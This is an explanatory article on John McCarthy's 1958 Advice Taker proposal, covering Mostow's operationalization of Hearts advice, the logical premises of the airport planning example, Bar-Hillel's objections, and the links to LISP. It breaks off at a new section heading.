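# McCarthy's Advice Taker and the problem of making advice executable

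## What it takes for a machine to follow advice

In artificial intelligence, advice-taking means improving a program's behaviour by telling it the kind of thing one would tell a human beginner, without rewriting its code or supplying worked examples. John McCarthy proposed the first such program, the Advice Taker, in 1958. Few researchers tried to build one until the late 1970s, when Jack Mostow, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, began writing programs that turned advice about the card game Hearts into procedures a computer could run.

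One piece of that advice is "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left". To lead is to play the first card of a round, and in Hearts a careless lead can leave a player with penalty cards. The advice is clear, and anyone who could see every hand could check within seconds whether a given lead would break it. But a player choosing a card has only their own hand, the cards on the table and a memory of earlier rounds, while the advice depends on the other players' hands, which are hidden. In a four-player game, someone who picks up thirteen cards knows only that the other 39 are split among three hands, and there are 39!/(13!)³ ways to split them, or about 84 quadrillion. A club lead would break the advice in only some of those deals.

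Mostow (1983) introduces his subject with this example in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*. He writes that trouble arises when advice refers to data or actions that the advice-taker does not have. The void-suit advice refers to data the player lacks, while "Avoid taking points", another piece of Hearts advice, refers to an unavailable action. The rules allow a player to put down a card, but whether that card takes points depends partly on what the others play after it.

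### The rules of Hearts

Hearts uses an ordinary pack of 52 cards, with thirteen in each of four suits, ranked from the two up to the ace. Play goes in rounds called tricks. One player leads a card, and the others each add one in turn. They must follow suit, which means playing a card of the suit led if they have one. A player with no cards in that suit is void in it and may play any card. The highest card of the suit led takes the trick, even if someone plays a higher card of another suit. Whoever takes the trick leads the next one.

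Taking tricks is usually bad because the lowest score wins. Each heart a player takes adds one point to their score and the queen of spades adds thirteen, for a total of 26 penalty points in each round. The exception is called shooting the moon. A player who takes all the hearts and the queen of spades escapes the penalty, and under the usual rules each opponent scores 26 instead. A player with a very strong hand may therefore want to take the tricks that everyone else is trying to lose.

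These rules explain the void-suit advice. Suppose Anna leads the king of clubs against two opponents. Ben has no clubs, so he can throw the queen of spades. Clara follows with the six of clubs. Anna's king is the highest club, so she takes all three cards and thirteen penalty points. If Ben had held a club, he would have had to play it, and Anna would have taken no points.

The advice is still a heuristic, a rule that usually helps but is not guaranteed to. If Anna had led the two of clubs, Ben could have thrown the same queen, and Clara's six would have taken it. Leading a suit in which Ben is void would then have been an excellent move. Some of the flaws in a program that follows advice come from the advice itself.

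Mostow worked with a three-player variant of Hearts, which Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues later adopted from his doctoral thesis for their experiments in *Learning to Use Operational Advice*. The variant allows shooting the moon and gives a special role to the jack of diamonds, which in common versions takes ten points off the score of whoever captures it. It leaves out passing, the step in the standard game where players hand unwanted cards to a neighbour before the first trick. Since players don't know where any three passed cards are, as they would in the standard game, they must infer everything about the two other hands from the play.

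Hearts also suits the study of advice because good players pass on general guidance to beginners. The teaching notes *Example Learning System*, from Cardiff University's computer science department, describe Hearts as a game of partial information with no known algorithm for winning.

### Advice and operational advice

Advice here means a statement that a person, the adviser, gives a program to improve how it does a task, without spelling out every step. It can be imperative or declarative. An imperative sentence gives an instruction, as the void-suit advice does. A declarative sentence makes a claim, such as "an opponent with no clubs can throw the queen of spades on a club trick". That sentence contains no instruction, but a player who knows the aim of the game can work out from it when to hold back a club.

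A program can carry out advice as it stands if the advice is operational, meaning that it mentions only data the program can obtain and actions it can take. "Play your lowest club" is operational for a Hearts program, at least while the program has a club and the rules permit the play. The program cannot carry out the void-suit advice, even though it is also an imperative, so grammar does not determine whether a program can use a piece of advice.

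Whether advice is operational therefore depends on who has to follow it. A program that deals the cards and keeps all the hands in memory can use the void-suit advice as it is, but a player at the table needs it converted first. Operational advice also isn't necessarily good. For example, "Always play your highest card" is operational but would lose most games.

Operationalization is the conversion of advice that fails the test into a procedure that the program can run. Mostow and Hayes-Roth, in *Operationalizing Heuristics*, define it as turning well-defined but non-effective expressions into ones that a machine can execute effectively. They use "effective" as the theory of computation does, for a procedure that someone could carry out mechanically, step by step, with no further judgement. Requiring the advice to be "well-defined" narrows the problem a good deal, because it excludes advice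 such as "play sensibly", where two experts might disagree about whether a given move complied. The void-suit advice is well-defined, since nobody would disagree about it once the hands were face up. A program could understand that advice perfectly and still have no way to act on it, so better understanding of English would not by itself remove the difficulty.

Mostow added the qualification in 1983 that the executable procedure may be heuristic. A player can estimate from the cards already played whether an opponent is void, and use that estimate to follow the advice. Such a procedure will sometimes forbid a safe lead and sometimes allow a dangerous one, so the program only approximates the advice. How closely it does so depends on the conversion, and the same advice may have several conversions that err in different situations.

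People seem to do much of this without noticing. Fürnkranz and colleagues remark that high-level advice is often enough for a human apprentice but is much harder for a machine to put into practice. They offer this as a starting assumption and do not test it. It is plausible for Hearts, though, since most beginners who hear the void-suit advice will start watching for opponents who fail to follow suit, without being told to.

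### Five steps from advice to action

Making advice operational is one stage of a longer process. *Automated Advice Taking*, another page of the Cardiff notes, divides the process into five steps:

1. Request: the program prompts the adviser, either with a general question or with one about a specific shortcoming in its knowledge.
2. Interpret: the program translates the advice into its internal representation.
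3. Operationalize: the program converts the translated advice into a form that the part of it doing the task can use.
4. Integrate: the program adds the result to its existing knowledge, taking care not to introduce redundancy or contradiction.
5. Evaluate: the program checks the new knowledge for errors, after which the steps can begin again.

The system that Mostow and Hayes-Roth outline follows much the same steps. It starts with advice already given, translates it, makes it operational, integrates it with other advice and applies it to the task.

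Few programs do all five steps unaided, and when a program omits a step, a person usually does it instead. Mostow's first Hearts program, FOO (First Operational Operationalizer), needed this help with the second step. According to *Example Learning System*, a human had to rewrite the English advice as an expression in LISP, a programming language, before FOO could use it. This meant deciding what the words referred to and which of the program's terms matched them. A fair account of what such a program achieved has to exclude the human's contribution.

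The fourth step is harder than it looks, because pieces of advice that are each operational can still conflict. In the Hearts advice that Fürnkranz and colleagues adopted from Mostow, one rule for gaining the lead is to play a card that will take the current trick. Another rule is to play a card lower than the highest one played so far whenever the trick contains points. On a trick that contains points, the two rules select different cards, and neither includes anything about which should take priority.

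The trouble with the void-suit advice comes at the third step. The request is easy and the translation is short, but the program then reaches a condition it cannot check.

### Writing advice in logic

McCarthy intended advisers to address the Advice Taker in formal logic, and four pieces of notation are enough to follow his proposal. A predicate is a word for a property or relation, followed by the things it applies to in brackets. For example, void(Ben, clubs) means that Ben has no clubs left. A variable is a letter that stands for anything of the right kind, such as x or s in void(x, s). The arrow → marks an implication and means "if the left side holds, then so does the right". Modus ponens is the rule of inference that lets one conclude B from A and A → B.

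Here is the reasoning behind the void-suit advice in this notation, with x standing for any opponent and s for any suit:

void(x, s) → risky_lead(s)
void(Ben, clubs)

To use the two lines, a program first matches the second line against the left side of the first, which sets x to Ben and s to clubs. The implication then becomes void(Ben, clubs) → risky_lead(clubs), and the program derives a new sentence, risky_lead(clubs), by modus ponens.

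The example also shows that logic alone does not make advice executable. The adviser supplies the first line, which holds in every game. The second line is a fact about one deal, and Anna cannot see it. With only the first line, a program can draw no conclusion about clubs, however good its rules of inference. Writing advice in logic therefore completes the second of the five steps but does not advance the third. Even a program that has derived risky_lead(clubs) has not yet acted, because the sentence is declarative. Something else must connect it to the choice of a diamond or a spade instead of a club.

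Mostow's programs use a LISP-like notation that carries the same information with the brackets moved, so that void(Ben, clubs) becomes (void Ben clubs).

### What programs could do in 1958

When McCarthy made his proposal, programs could already reason in logic and improve with practice. The best-known program that reasoned in logic was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1956. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic.

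One of the Logic Theorist's main methods was to apply modus ponens in reverse. To prove a formula B, the program searched its axioms and earlier theorems for one of the form A → B, then tried to prove A. There were usually many candidates, each leading to more, and trying them all would have taken far too long, so Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote heuristics into the code for choosing which ones to pursue. A logician who saw a better way to choose could not simply tell the program, because changing the heuristics meant reprogramming it.

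Arthur Samuel's checkers program, written at IBM, did get better without reprogramming. It judged a board position by adding up a set of measured features, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a number the program calculates from the board, such as one side's advantage in pieces, and each w sets how much that number counts and whether it counts for or against. The program searched some moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and played towards the best of them. Samuel supplied the features, and the program adjusted the weights as it played. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reports that a program could learn in eight or ten hours of machine play to play better than the person who wrote it. It started with the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features whose weights, and even signs, nobody had specified.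 He calls that list redundant and incomplete.

Every feature on the list was operational from the outset because Samuel had written each one as a calculation on the board, where the full state of a checkers game is visible. He had himself converted his knowledge of the game into a form the program could use. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that Samuel already saw this dependence on carefully selected features as the main deficiency of his approach. They describe advice-taking, with Mostow's work as one example, as an attempt to overcome this deficiency through collaboration between person and machine. In Samuel's program, the collaboration ended once the list was complete. If a strong player noticed a danger that none of the features measured, no change in the weights could represent it, and the player could only ask Samuel to write another feature.

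## The Advice Taker proposal of 1958

Samuel's checkers program was also John McCarthy's example of how little machines could yet learn. McCarthy had just become an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he presented the Advice Taker at a symposium in Teddington, England. The symposium ran from 24 to 27 November 1958, according to History of Information's *The First International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence*. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) describes a program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. People would improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", and would need little if any knowledge of the program to do so.

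The Logic Theorist and Herbert Gelernter's geometry program solved problems within a formal system, but their heuristics were written into the code. McCarthy wanted to write the heuristics in the same language as the facts, so that an adviser could change either by adding a sentence. In an annotated list of his publications, he later called the Advice Taker paper probably the first on logical AI, meaning work that uses logic to represent what a program knows.

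### Telling before learning

McCarthy's ultimate aim was a program that learns from experience as effectively as people do. Samuel's checkers program adjusted its weights, and it could also store earlier games and vary its play in positions from which it had lost before. McCarthy regarded both as simple changes of a kind the programmer had anticipated. He contrasted them with learning the principle of the opposition in checkers, which concerns whose turn it is when pieces face each other and one side will have to give way. A person can learn this principle from a few sentences, but McCarthy writes that no existing or proposed learning scheme could discover anything so abstract.

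One known method had no such limit in principle. A machine that can simulate any behaviour can try behaviours one after another and keep those that work. Researchers had represented the candidate behaviours as networks of simplified nerve cells, as Turing machines (the idealised computers of mathematical logic) and as ordinary computer programs. McCarthy's first objection is that interesting behaviours are extremely rare among the possible ones. Ten words of memory in the IBM 704, the computer his group used, held 360 bits, which can form about 10¹⁰⁸ patterns, almost all of them useless as programs.

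McCarthy thought his second objection more important. A change in behaviour that a person would describe as small may not be small or simple in the machine's own terms. Suppose a Hearts program ignores voids when it leads. An adviser can state the correction in one sentence, but making it in machine code means setting aside memory for which opponents have failed to follow which suits, adding instructions to update that memory after every card, and changing the routine that picks a lead. None of these changes improves the play without the others, so a machine that altered its code a little at a time would have no evidence that it was making progress.

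McCarthy compares this with a species whose genes were a set of blueprints. A mutation would then usually produce a wart, parts that failed to meet, or a blueprint too garbled to build an animal from. In real genes, small changes can produce many interesting changes in the animal, though he admits that it is very difficult to see how.

From this he draws the principle behind the whole project, that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". Samuel's program fits the principle in a small way, since a person could have entered its learned weights by hand but could not have told it about the opposition. McCarthy offers little argument for the principle beyond saying that a machine most likely needs a fairly simple way to represent an abstraction before it can discover one. Neural networks have since acquired abstract skills that nobody could have dictated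 to them, so the principle is more useful as a reason to work first on programs that can be told things than as a general law of learning.

### Common sense and the five requirements

McCarthy says a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a sufficiently wide class of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows. For example, suppose a Hearts program has the rule about following suit, and someone tells it that Ben threw a diamond on a club trick. A program with common sense would conclude without prompting that Ben has no clubs. The adviser could therefore leave out obvious consequences, as people do when they talk to each other.

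McCarthy doesn't say how wide a class of consequences must be to count as "sufficiently wide". The word "immediate" is more important, because nobody could expect a program to deduce all the consequences. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but people who have learned the rules don't know the answer, and nobody considers this a lack of common sense.

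He then lists five features that a system would need if it were to develop intelligence of human order:

1. It can represent every possible behaviour, so it must be able either to construct arbitrary automata or to write programs in a general-purpose language.
2. Interesting changes in its behaviour have a simple expression.
3. All but the most routine aspects of its behaviour are open to improvement, including the mechanism that does the improving.
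4. It has or develops concepts of partial success, because decisive successes and failures come too rarely on difficult problems.
5. It can create subroutines and use them as units in larger procedures. Since a subroutine is not usually good or bad in itself, the system also needs some idea of which ones are interesting or powerful, and under what conditions.

A blind search through machine code meets the first requirement but not the second. McCarthy says that his work concentrates mainly on the second, and that early versions of the Advice Taker would deal only with being told how to improve. His test is whether an adviser can tell the program to make a specific improvement while knowing no more about its internal structure or previous knowledge than is needed to instruct a human. Once the program passed this test, people might be able to tell it how to learn from experience.

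### Statements and instructions

McCarthy observes that people instruct each other mainly with declarative sentences about the situation, adding a few imperatives to say what they want. He wanted advisers to instruct the Advice Taker the same way, instead of with the sequence of imperative sentences that people mainly use to program a computer.

McCarthy lists two advantages of imperatives. A procedure written in imperatives is already laid out, so the machine carries it out faster. The programmer can also start with a machine in a basic state, without having to assume any prior knowledge.

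McCarthy lists four advantages of declaratives. A machine can combine them with its previous knowledge. They have logical consequences, and a designer can arrange for the machine to have the simpler ones available. Their meaning depends much less on their order, which makes afterthoughts easier. Someone who forgot to mention that the car is at home can add the fact at the end of the conversation, without having to find the right place to insert it, as a programmer must with a forgotten step in a procedure. Their effect also depends less on the state of the system, so the adviser needs to know less about it.

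This advantage applies more to adding facts than to correcting conclusions. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion that followed from the old ones. If a rule lets the program conclude that it can drive, telling it that the car has a flat tyre will not remove that conclusion. Somebody would have to find and rewrite the rule, which would require the knowledge of the program's contents that McCarthy hoped they would not need.

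### The parts of the design

The basic unit of the Advice Taker is the expression, which is either a single term, such as "desk", or a sequence of other expressions. The machine would hold expressions in memory as list structures, so at(I, desk) would be a list of three items. Each cell contains an item or a pointer to another list, along with the address of the next cell. An expression can therefore grow or nest without needing a fixed-size block of memory.

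Some expressions act as declarative sentences in a logical system. McCarthy leaves the exact system open, but he expects it to have a single rule of inference that combines modus ponens with substitution for variables. Combining them keeps the program from generating too many special cases. For example, the program might have the premise that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. The airport example below has six names for people, places and things, so substitution alone could produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 special cases of this premise. The combined rule would write down a conclusion only where the program already had both conditions, which happens three times on the first pass given the example's five facts about location.

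The immediate deduction routine applies the rule. It takes a set of premises and returns a set of conclusions. In the first version, these are all the conclusions that follow in one step. McCarthy allows that later versions might add other conclusions of interest, but the routine would never use heuristics that depend on the subject under discussion.

McCarthy expected the "intelligence, if any, of the advice taker" to lie in the procedures that chose which premises this routine received, not in the routine itself. Applying the routine to everything the program knew at once would take too long.

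The program would look for premises in property lists. McCarthy counts an expression as an object if the program holds information about it beyond what follows from the form of its name. He says that the number 3812 is not an object for most people, but that 1776 is one for most Americans because they have stored the fact that the American Revolution started in that year. Every object has a property list containing such facts. The list may also contain a conclusion that follows from the name, if deriving it again would take too much work. Sentence patterns can have property lists too, so the program can store rules about getting somewhere under the pattern want(at(I, x)).

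The program runs in a cycle of deducing and obeying. It applies the immediate deduction routine to a list of premises and obeys the conclusions that are imperative sentences. An imperative may make it print a sentence, move sentences from one list to another, or run the deduce-and-obey routine again. The last of these lets an adviser influence the reasoning itself, because a new sentence can change which premises the program examines next.

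Three further lists start the process. The main list holds the problem. An observation routine inspects the main list and writes statements about it on a list called "observations of the main list". The standing orders are a small, almost permanent list of sentences about how to respond to such observations. The program applies deduce-and-obey to the observations and the standing orders together.

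### The route to the airport

In McCarthy's worked example, a traveller, called I in the formulas, is sitting at a desk at home and wants to go to the airport. The car is at home too. The solution is to walk to the car and drive it to the airport. In *Getting to the Airport*, Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues call this the oldest planning problem in AI.

These are the premises, with McCarthy's numbers. A comma between conditions means "and". In premises 8 and 9, a, p and q replace McCarthy's x, y and z, with a standing for an area and p and q for places within it.

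| No. | Premise | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at(I, desk) | I am at the desk. |
| 2 | at(desk, home) | The desk is at home. |
| 3 | at(car, home) | The car is at home. |
| 4 | at(home, county) | Home is in the county. |
| 5 | at(airport, county) | The airport is in the county. |
| 6 | at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z) | If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. |
| 8 | walkable(a), at(p, a), at(q, a), at(I, p) → can(go(p, q, walking)) | If p and q lie in a walkable area and I am at p, I can walk from p to q. |
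| 9 | drivable(a), at(p, a), at(q, a), at(car, p), at(I, car) → can(go(p, q, driving)) | If p and q lie in a drivable area, the car is at p and I am at the car, I can drive from p to q. |
| 10 | walkable(home) | Home is walkable. |
| 11 | drivable(county) | The county is drivable. |
| 12 | did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y) | Once I have gone from x to y, I am at y. |
| 13 | want(at(I, airport)) | I want to be at the airport. |
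| 14 | (x → can(y)), (did(y) → z) → canachult(x, y, z) | If I can do y when x holds, and z holds once I have done y, then y leads from x to z. |
| 15 | canachult(x, y, z), canachult(z, u, v) → canachult(x, prog(y, u), v) | If y leads from x to z, and u leads from z to v, then y followed by u leads from x to v. |
| 16 | x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y) | If x holds, y followed by z leads from x to w, and I want w, then do y. |

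There is no premise 7 because McCarthy offers two versions of premise 6. The alternative version replaces it with premise 6′, which states that "at" is transitive, and premise 7′, which states what transitivity means for any relation. His count of sixteen premises fits that version, while the version above has fifteen.

The name "canachult" seems to abbreviate "can achieve ultimately". In premises 14 to 16, some variables stand for whole sentences, such as at(I, desk), and others for actions. The expression prog(y, u) is the program that does y and then u.

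McCarthy lists eight propositions that the program must deduce, in more or less this order. He does not say which premises each one needs, but it is possible to work that out. The first is about walking:

at(I, desk) → can(go(desk, car, walking))

It comes from premise 8, with home substituted for a, the desk for p and the car for q. Premise 10 supplies walkable(home), premise 2 supplies at(desk, home), and premise 3 supplies at(car, home). The fourth condition, at(I, desk), remains on the left of the arrow.

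The second proposition is about driving:

at(I, car) → can(go(home, airport, driving))

This is premise 9, with the county substituted for a, home for p and the airport for q. Premises 11, 4, 5 and 3 supply drivable(county), at(home, county), at(airport, county) and at(car, home). Again one condition remains, this time necessarily, because the traveller is not yet at the car. Plain modus ponens lets the program conclude nothing until it has the whole left side of an implication. Here the program removes the conditions it can satisfy and keeps the other, but McCarthy does not give a rule for this.

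Premise 12 then gives the results of the two journeys:

did(go(desk, car, walking)) → at(I, car)
did(go(home, airport, driving)) → at(I, airport)

Premise 14 joins each ability to its result. The first and third propositions give the fifth, and the second and fourth give the sixth:

canachult(at(I, desk), go(desk, car, walking), at(I, car))
canachult(at(I, car), go(home, airport, driving), at(I, airport))

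The walk ends in the situation where the drive begins, so premise 15 can chain them into the seventh proposition. Here it is with "walk" as shorthand for go(desk, car, walking) and "drive" as shorthand for go(home, airport, driving):

canachult(at(I, desk), prog(walk, drive), at(I, airport))

Premise 16 needs three things. Premise 1 provides the present situation, at(I, desk). The seventh proposition provides the two-step program, and premise 13 provides the wish. The conclusion is an imperative sentence:

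do(go(desk, car, walking))

Once the program has deduced this sentence, it acts. The conclusion is only the first action of the plan. In his reply to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in *Discussion of the Paper*, McCarthy stressed that he did not intend the program to deduce at(I, airport).

The derivation uses every premise in the table except premise 6, which states that "at" is transitive. McCarthy says that the program will need this fact, but the list already includes each location that premises 8 and 9 require. The program would need the rule if, for example, the car were in a garage and the garage were at home, because it would have to infer at(car, home) before it could use premise 8. Transitivity also matters in *Axioms for the airport problem*, where McCarthy (1983) rewrites the premises. The new axioms establish that the traveller is at the car and the car is at the airport, which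 leaves one more inference to at(I, airport). McCarthy lists no rule for that inference, and he remarks that his new axiom about walking is incompatible with the transitivity of "at".

A more serious gap appears when the traveller reaches the car. Only the drive remains, but premise 16 applies to two-part programs of the form prog(y, z), so it does not cover a single action. McCarthy knew the system would have to treat a single action as a one-step program, but he says he had not yet worked out the details. As printed, the premises support the order to walk to the car better than the order to drive away in it.

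There are also misprints, but none changes the argument. The Stanford reprint of 1963 has "program" instead of "prog" in the seventh proposition, and a later passage has want(I, x) where the sense requires want(at(I, x)). A retyped computer file that gives its source as McCarthy (1960), *Programs with Common Sense*, repeats the second mistake and adds others. It drops a bracket in premise 9 and calls the goal, which is numbered 13, the 14th premise. It also has an arrow instead of a comma in the seventh proposition, which leaves canachult with two arguments instead of the three its definition requires.

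In the airport example, the program can check each condition or already has it in memory. McCarthy assumes a routine that answers the question "where am I", which makes at(I, desk) operational. A Hearts player has no routine that answers "is Ben void in clubs". The airport example therefore tests whether a program can get from declarative sentences to an action, but not whether it can use advice that depends on hidden data.

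### Finding the premises

McCarthy writes that the example raises the questions of how the program collects the premises and how the deduction proceeds once it has them. He says he cannot fully answer either.

The second question matters even with this short list, because the premises allow many useless deductions. The desk and the car are both at home, so premise 8 yields four conditional statements about walking, including one about walking from the desk to the desk, which leads from at(I, desk) to at(I, desk). Premise 15 can put this walk before the real plan, and premise 16 then gives do(go(desk, desk, walking)). This deduction is as valid as the one McCarthy wanted, so something outside the immediate deduction routine has to select the useful conclusion.

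On the first question, McCarthy argues that a machine as competent as a human at finding its way around would already have nearly all the premises in memory. The exceptions are premise 13, which sets the goal, and premise 1, which comes from the "where am I" routine. He also requires that no remembered premise be so specific that including it amounts to anticipating this particular problem. Otherwise, he says, one could not claim that the program exhibits common sense.

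The condition rules out a premise such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". In his reply to Bar-Hillel, McCarthy explained that a machine would need such a sentence for every pair of places it knew. People do not remember all these sentences, so giving them to the machine would be cheating. A hundred places make 4,950 pairs. Premise 9 can replace those sentences if the program knows which area each place is in and where the car is.

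McCarthy tentatively describes the search as follows. At the start, the main list contains only want(at(I, airport)). The observation routine records that the only statement on the list has the form want(u(x)). From this record and the standing orders, the program deduces that it should copy statements from certain property lists. It first tries the most specific heading, want(at(I, airport)), and finds nothing, since it has presumably never dealt with this trip before. Next it tries want(at(I, x)), the general problem of getting somewhere, and finds premises 6, 8, 9 and 12, together with an instruction to observe where the traveller is, which produces premise 1. The most general heading, want(x), supplies premises 14, 15 and 16.

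The program then looks for anything filed about going from the desk to the airport, and again finds nothing. Further heuristics would then start a search for a place that contains both the traveller and the airport. Working upwards from the desk, the program reaches home and then the county. Working upwards from the airport, it reaches the county at once. This leads it to premise 9, the driving rule, which requires the traveller to be at the car. A similar search for a place containing both the desk and the car stops at home and leads to premise 8. The program finds the facts about where things are during these searches. Premise 6 may actually be used here, because only transitivity connects a traveller at the desk with the county.

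Several parts of this account are missing. McCarthy had not worked out the contents of the standing orders, and he wrote the observation in English because he had not settled on a formal notation for such statements. He does not say how the program finds premises 10 and 11, though the property lists of home and the county would be natural places to look. Premises 8 and 9 appear twice, first from the heading want(at(I, x)) and then as results of the later search. He hoped to formalise the heuristics in another paper. The program's intelligence was supposed to lie in its choice of premises, which is the least finished part of the design.

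Whoever fills the property lists also makes much of that choice. A person who files the walking and driving rules under want(at(I, x)) has already decided that they are relevant to getting somewhere. McCarthy does not explain how a new sentence from an adviser would reach the right heading. If the adviser had to put it there, they would need to know how the program organises its memory, and the program would fail McCarthy's own test. If the program had to file the sentence, it would need a way to judge which future problems the sentence might help with.

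McCarthy noticed that many of the high-level sentences have the form of a stimulus and a response. When the program meets a certain kind of goal, it looks in a certain place, without reasoning about whether to do so. He conjectured, without offering evidence, that unconscious and conscious thought in people might divide in the same way, between heuristics they simply obey and statements they use as premises in deductions.

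### What existed, and the link with LISP

The Advice Taker was still a design when McCarthy presented it, and programming had not started. He described it as a joint project with Marvin Minsky, then an assistant professor of mathematics at MIT, but added that Minsky was not responsible for the views in the paper. In the discussion at Teddington, Oliver Selfridge, defending McCarthy, said that McCarthy would be the first to admit that his program was not working.

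Sources give different dates for the conference. McCarthy's retyped file dates it to December 1958, while Lifschitz and colleagues place it in 1959, the year the proceedings appeared. The 1963 reprint and an early MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky both give the November 1958 dates.

In that report, in *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Minsky explain why a programming language came first. Their main difficulty was that programs for testing heuristic methods took too long to write. The group therefore put most of its effort into better ways of communicating with a computer. One was the Advice Taker, which would accept declarative as well as imperative sentences. The other was a language for manipulating symbolic expressions, in which they planned to program the Advice Taker.

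The language became LISP, short for "list processor". McCarthy (1960) states in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I* that his group designed it to support experiments with the Advice Taker. The main requirement was a system for handling expressions that represented declarative and imperative sentences, so that the Advice Taker could make deductions from them. The abstract of a conference paper by McCarthy, in *LISP*, reads, "We are developing it in order to program the Advice Taker".

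LISP had other origins as well. In *History of Lisp*, McCarthy (1979) traces his wish for such a language to the summer of 1956, when Newell, Shaw and Simon described the list-processing language behind the Logic Theorist. He was also advising IBM on its geometry program. In the summer of 1958 he chose the differentiation of algebraic expressions as a sample problem, which led him to write recursive functions with conditional expressions. These became central to LISP. His research towards the Advice Taker gave him another reason to use list processing, since list structures seemed suitable for representing sentences. Property lists were among the theoretical ideas of the Advice Taker, and the first implementation of LISP gave one to each atom, the basic symbol of the language.

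LISP advanced much faster than the Advice Taker, the program it was meant to serve. A later progress report by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists twenty LISP subroutines that the group had translated by hand and checked on the IBM 704, a working routine for differentiating simple functions, and a draft compiler. It includes the Advice Taker among the projects on which work "continues", along with visual pattern recognition and an artificial hand. According to the report, the group still hoped the Advice Taker would provide a flexibility in describing processes that LISP would not. In his 1960 LISP paper, McCarthy still called the Advice Taker "a proposed system".

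## Objections to the Advice Taker and attempts to build it

The discussion after McCarthy's talk at Teddington raised most of the problems that later researchers met when they tried to build the Advice Taker. The main critic was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. He began by saying that the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed, and that McCarthy would probably be the first to admit it.

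### The exchange at Teddington

Bar-Hillel left McCarthy's philosophical assumptions aside for lack of time and went through the airport example, whose premises include the rule that "at" is transitive. He supposed that "at" meant something like being part of a thing or in its immediate neighbourhood, and on that reading the rule is false. A desk may be near a wall, and the wall near a road, without the desk being near the road. If nearness were transitive, he said, everything would be near everything else.

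He also found it incredible that sound deduction could lead to the order to walk to the car. A taxi might be cheaper, or the traveller might cancel the flight. McCarthy had left out time as well, though a sensible answer depends on when the traveller must arrive, how far away the airport is and how fast the car goes.

Bar-Hillel said the decisive question was how a machine with "countless millions of facts" in memory would pick out the few it needed as premises. People often fail at this. He did not think a program could sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for whatever problem it was given. He judged this task 10¹⁰ orders of magnitude harder than finding heuristics for proofs in propositional logic, which, taken literally, is a factor of one followed by ten billion zeros.

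Bar-Hillel worried that the program would draw conclusions from false premises, but Oliver Selfridge, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, said he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises. He thought McCarthy was wrong to assume deductive logic at the outset, because logic has to be "concocted". He also thought the program should be judged by whether McCarthy could get it to work by making small changes to it, rather than by consistency. Nobody knew yet whether he could.

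### How far McCarthy's replies go

McCarthy replied that his symbol "at" stood for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it, and that he had not tried to formalise the English word. This meets the objection, because a desk inside a home inside a county is also inside the county.

Bar-Hillel had also asked why McCarthy said that a competent machine would already have the premises in memory. He considered the remark trivial if it meant only that a machine needs human knowledge to behave like a human. McCarthy replied that he had made the remark to explain why he used one general driving rule instead of a separate sentence for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of places in the county.

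The argument is sound, but general rules make the question of relevance harder. A general rule saves memory because the program can derive special cases when it needs them, but it can also derive cases it doesn't need. The walking rule gave four conditional statements for the desk and the car. For a house with a hundred things in it, the rule would give 10,000 statements, of which the traveller needs one.

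McCarthy replied to the taxi objection that he intended the logic to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises. He is right that the order to walk follows from the premises, since one of them directs the program to begin any two-step plan that leads from the present situation to something it wants. But Bar-Hillel could have objected to that premise. If an adviser added that one can walk to the telephone and then call a taxi, the program would derive both an order to walk to the telephone and an order to walk to the car, with no reason to prefer either.

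The absence of time damages McCarthy's example, though he treated it as one more simplification in a model he had not meant to be realistic. Once the traveller has walked to the car, the program can conclude at(I, car), but it still has at(I, desk) in memory, because ordinary logic has no way to withdraw a sentence. The premise that produced the order to walk therefore still applies, and the program can derive the same order again. Some routine outside the logic would have to delete the old location.

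McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model. He said the real disagreement was over his claim that the conceptual difficulties already arise in the simple model and that solving them would make the complexity easy to add. He had no new answer on relevance, and he did not address Selfridge's suggestion that a machine might have to develop its own logic.

### Black's question-answerer

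Bar-Hillel had doubted that McCarthy had taken even the first step towards a working program. Fischer Black, later famous for an option-pricing formula, took that step in his doctoral work at Harvard. Daniel Bobrow, who was writing a program at MIT to solve algebra problems stated in English, reported in June 1964 that Black had programmed a system that could do all of McCarthy's Advice Taker problems and could be adapted to accept a very limited subset of English. hopl.info's *STUDENT* reproduces part of Bobrow's report. According to the Computer History Museum's contents list, Marvin Minsky's 1968 collection included Black's paper, *A Deductive Question-Answering System*, and a version of McCarthy's.

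Bobrow describes Black's deductive system as equivalent to the propositional calculus, the logic of whole statements joined by words such as "and", "not" and "if". This logic is enough for McCarthy's airport problem. His premises contain variables, but the plan needs only a few instances of each, with names such as "desk" and "car" in place of the variables. The program then has to chain the resulting statements together. But propositional logic cannot express a question such as "is there any sequence of actions that ends at the airport?", which asks whether something exists without naming it.

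Black's success shows that a machine could carry out the deduction McCarthy had written down. It is weak evidence that a machine could pick out the relevant premises for itself, because almost all the premises in McCarthy's printed problem are needed for the answer.

### Adding time

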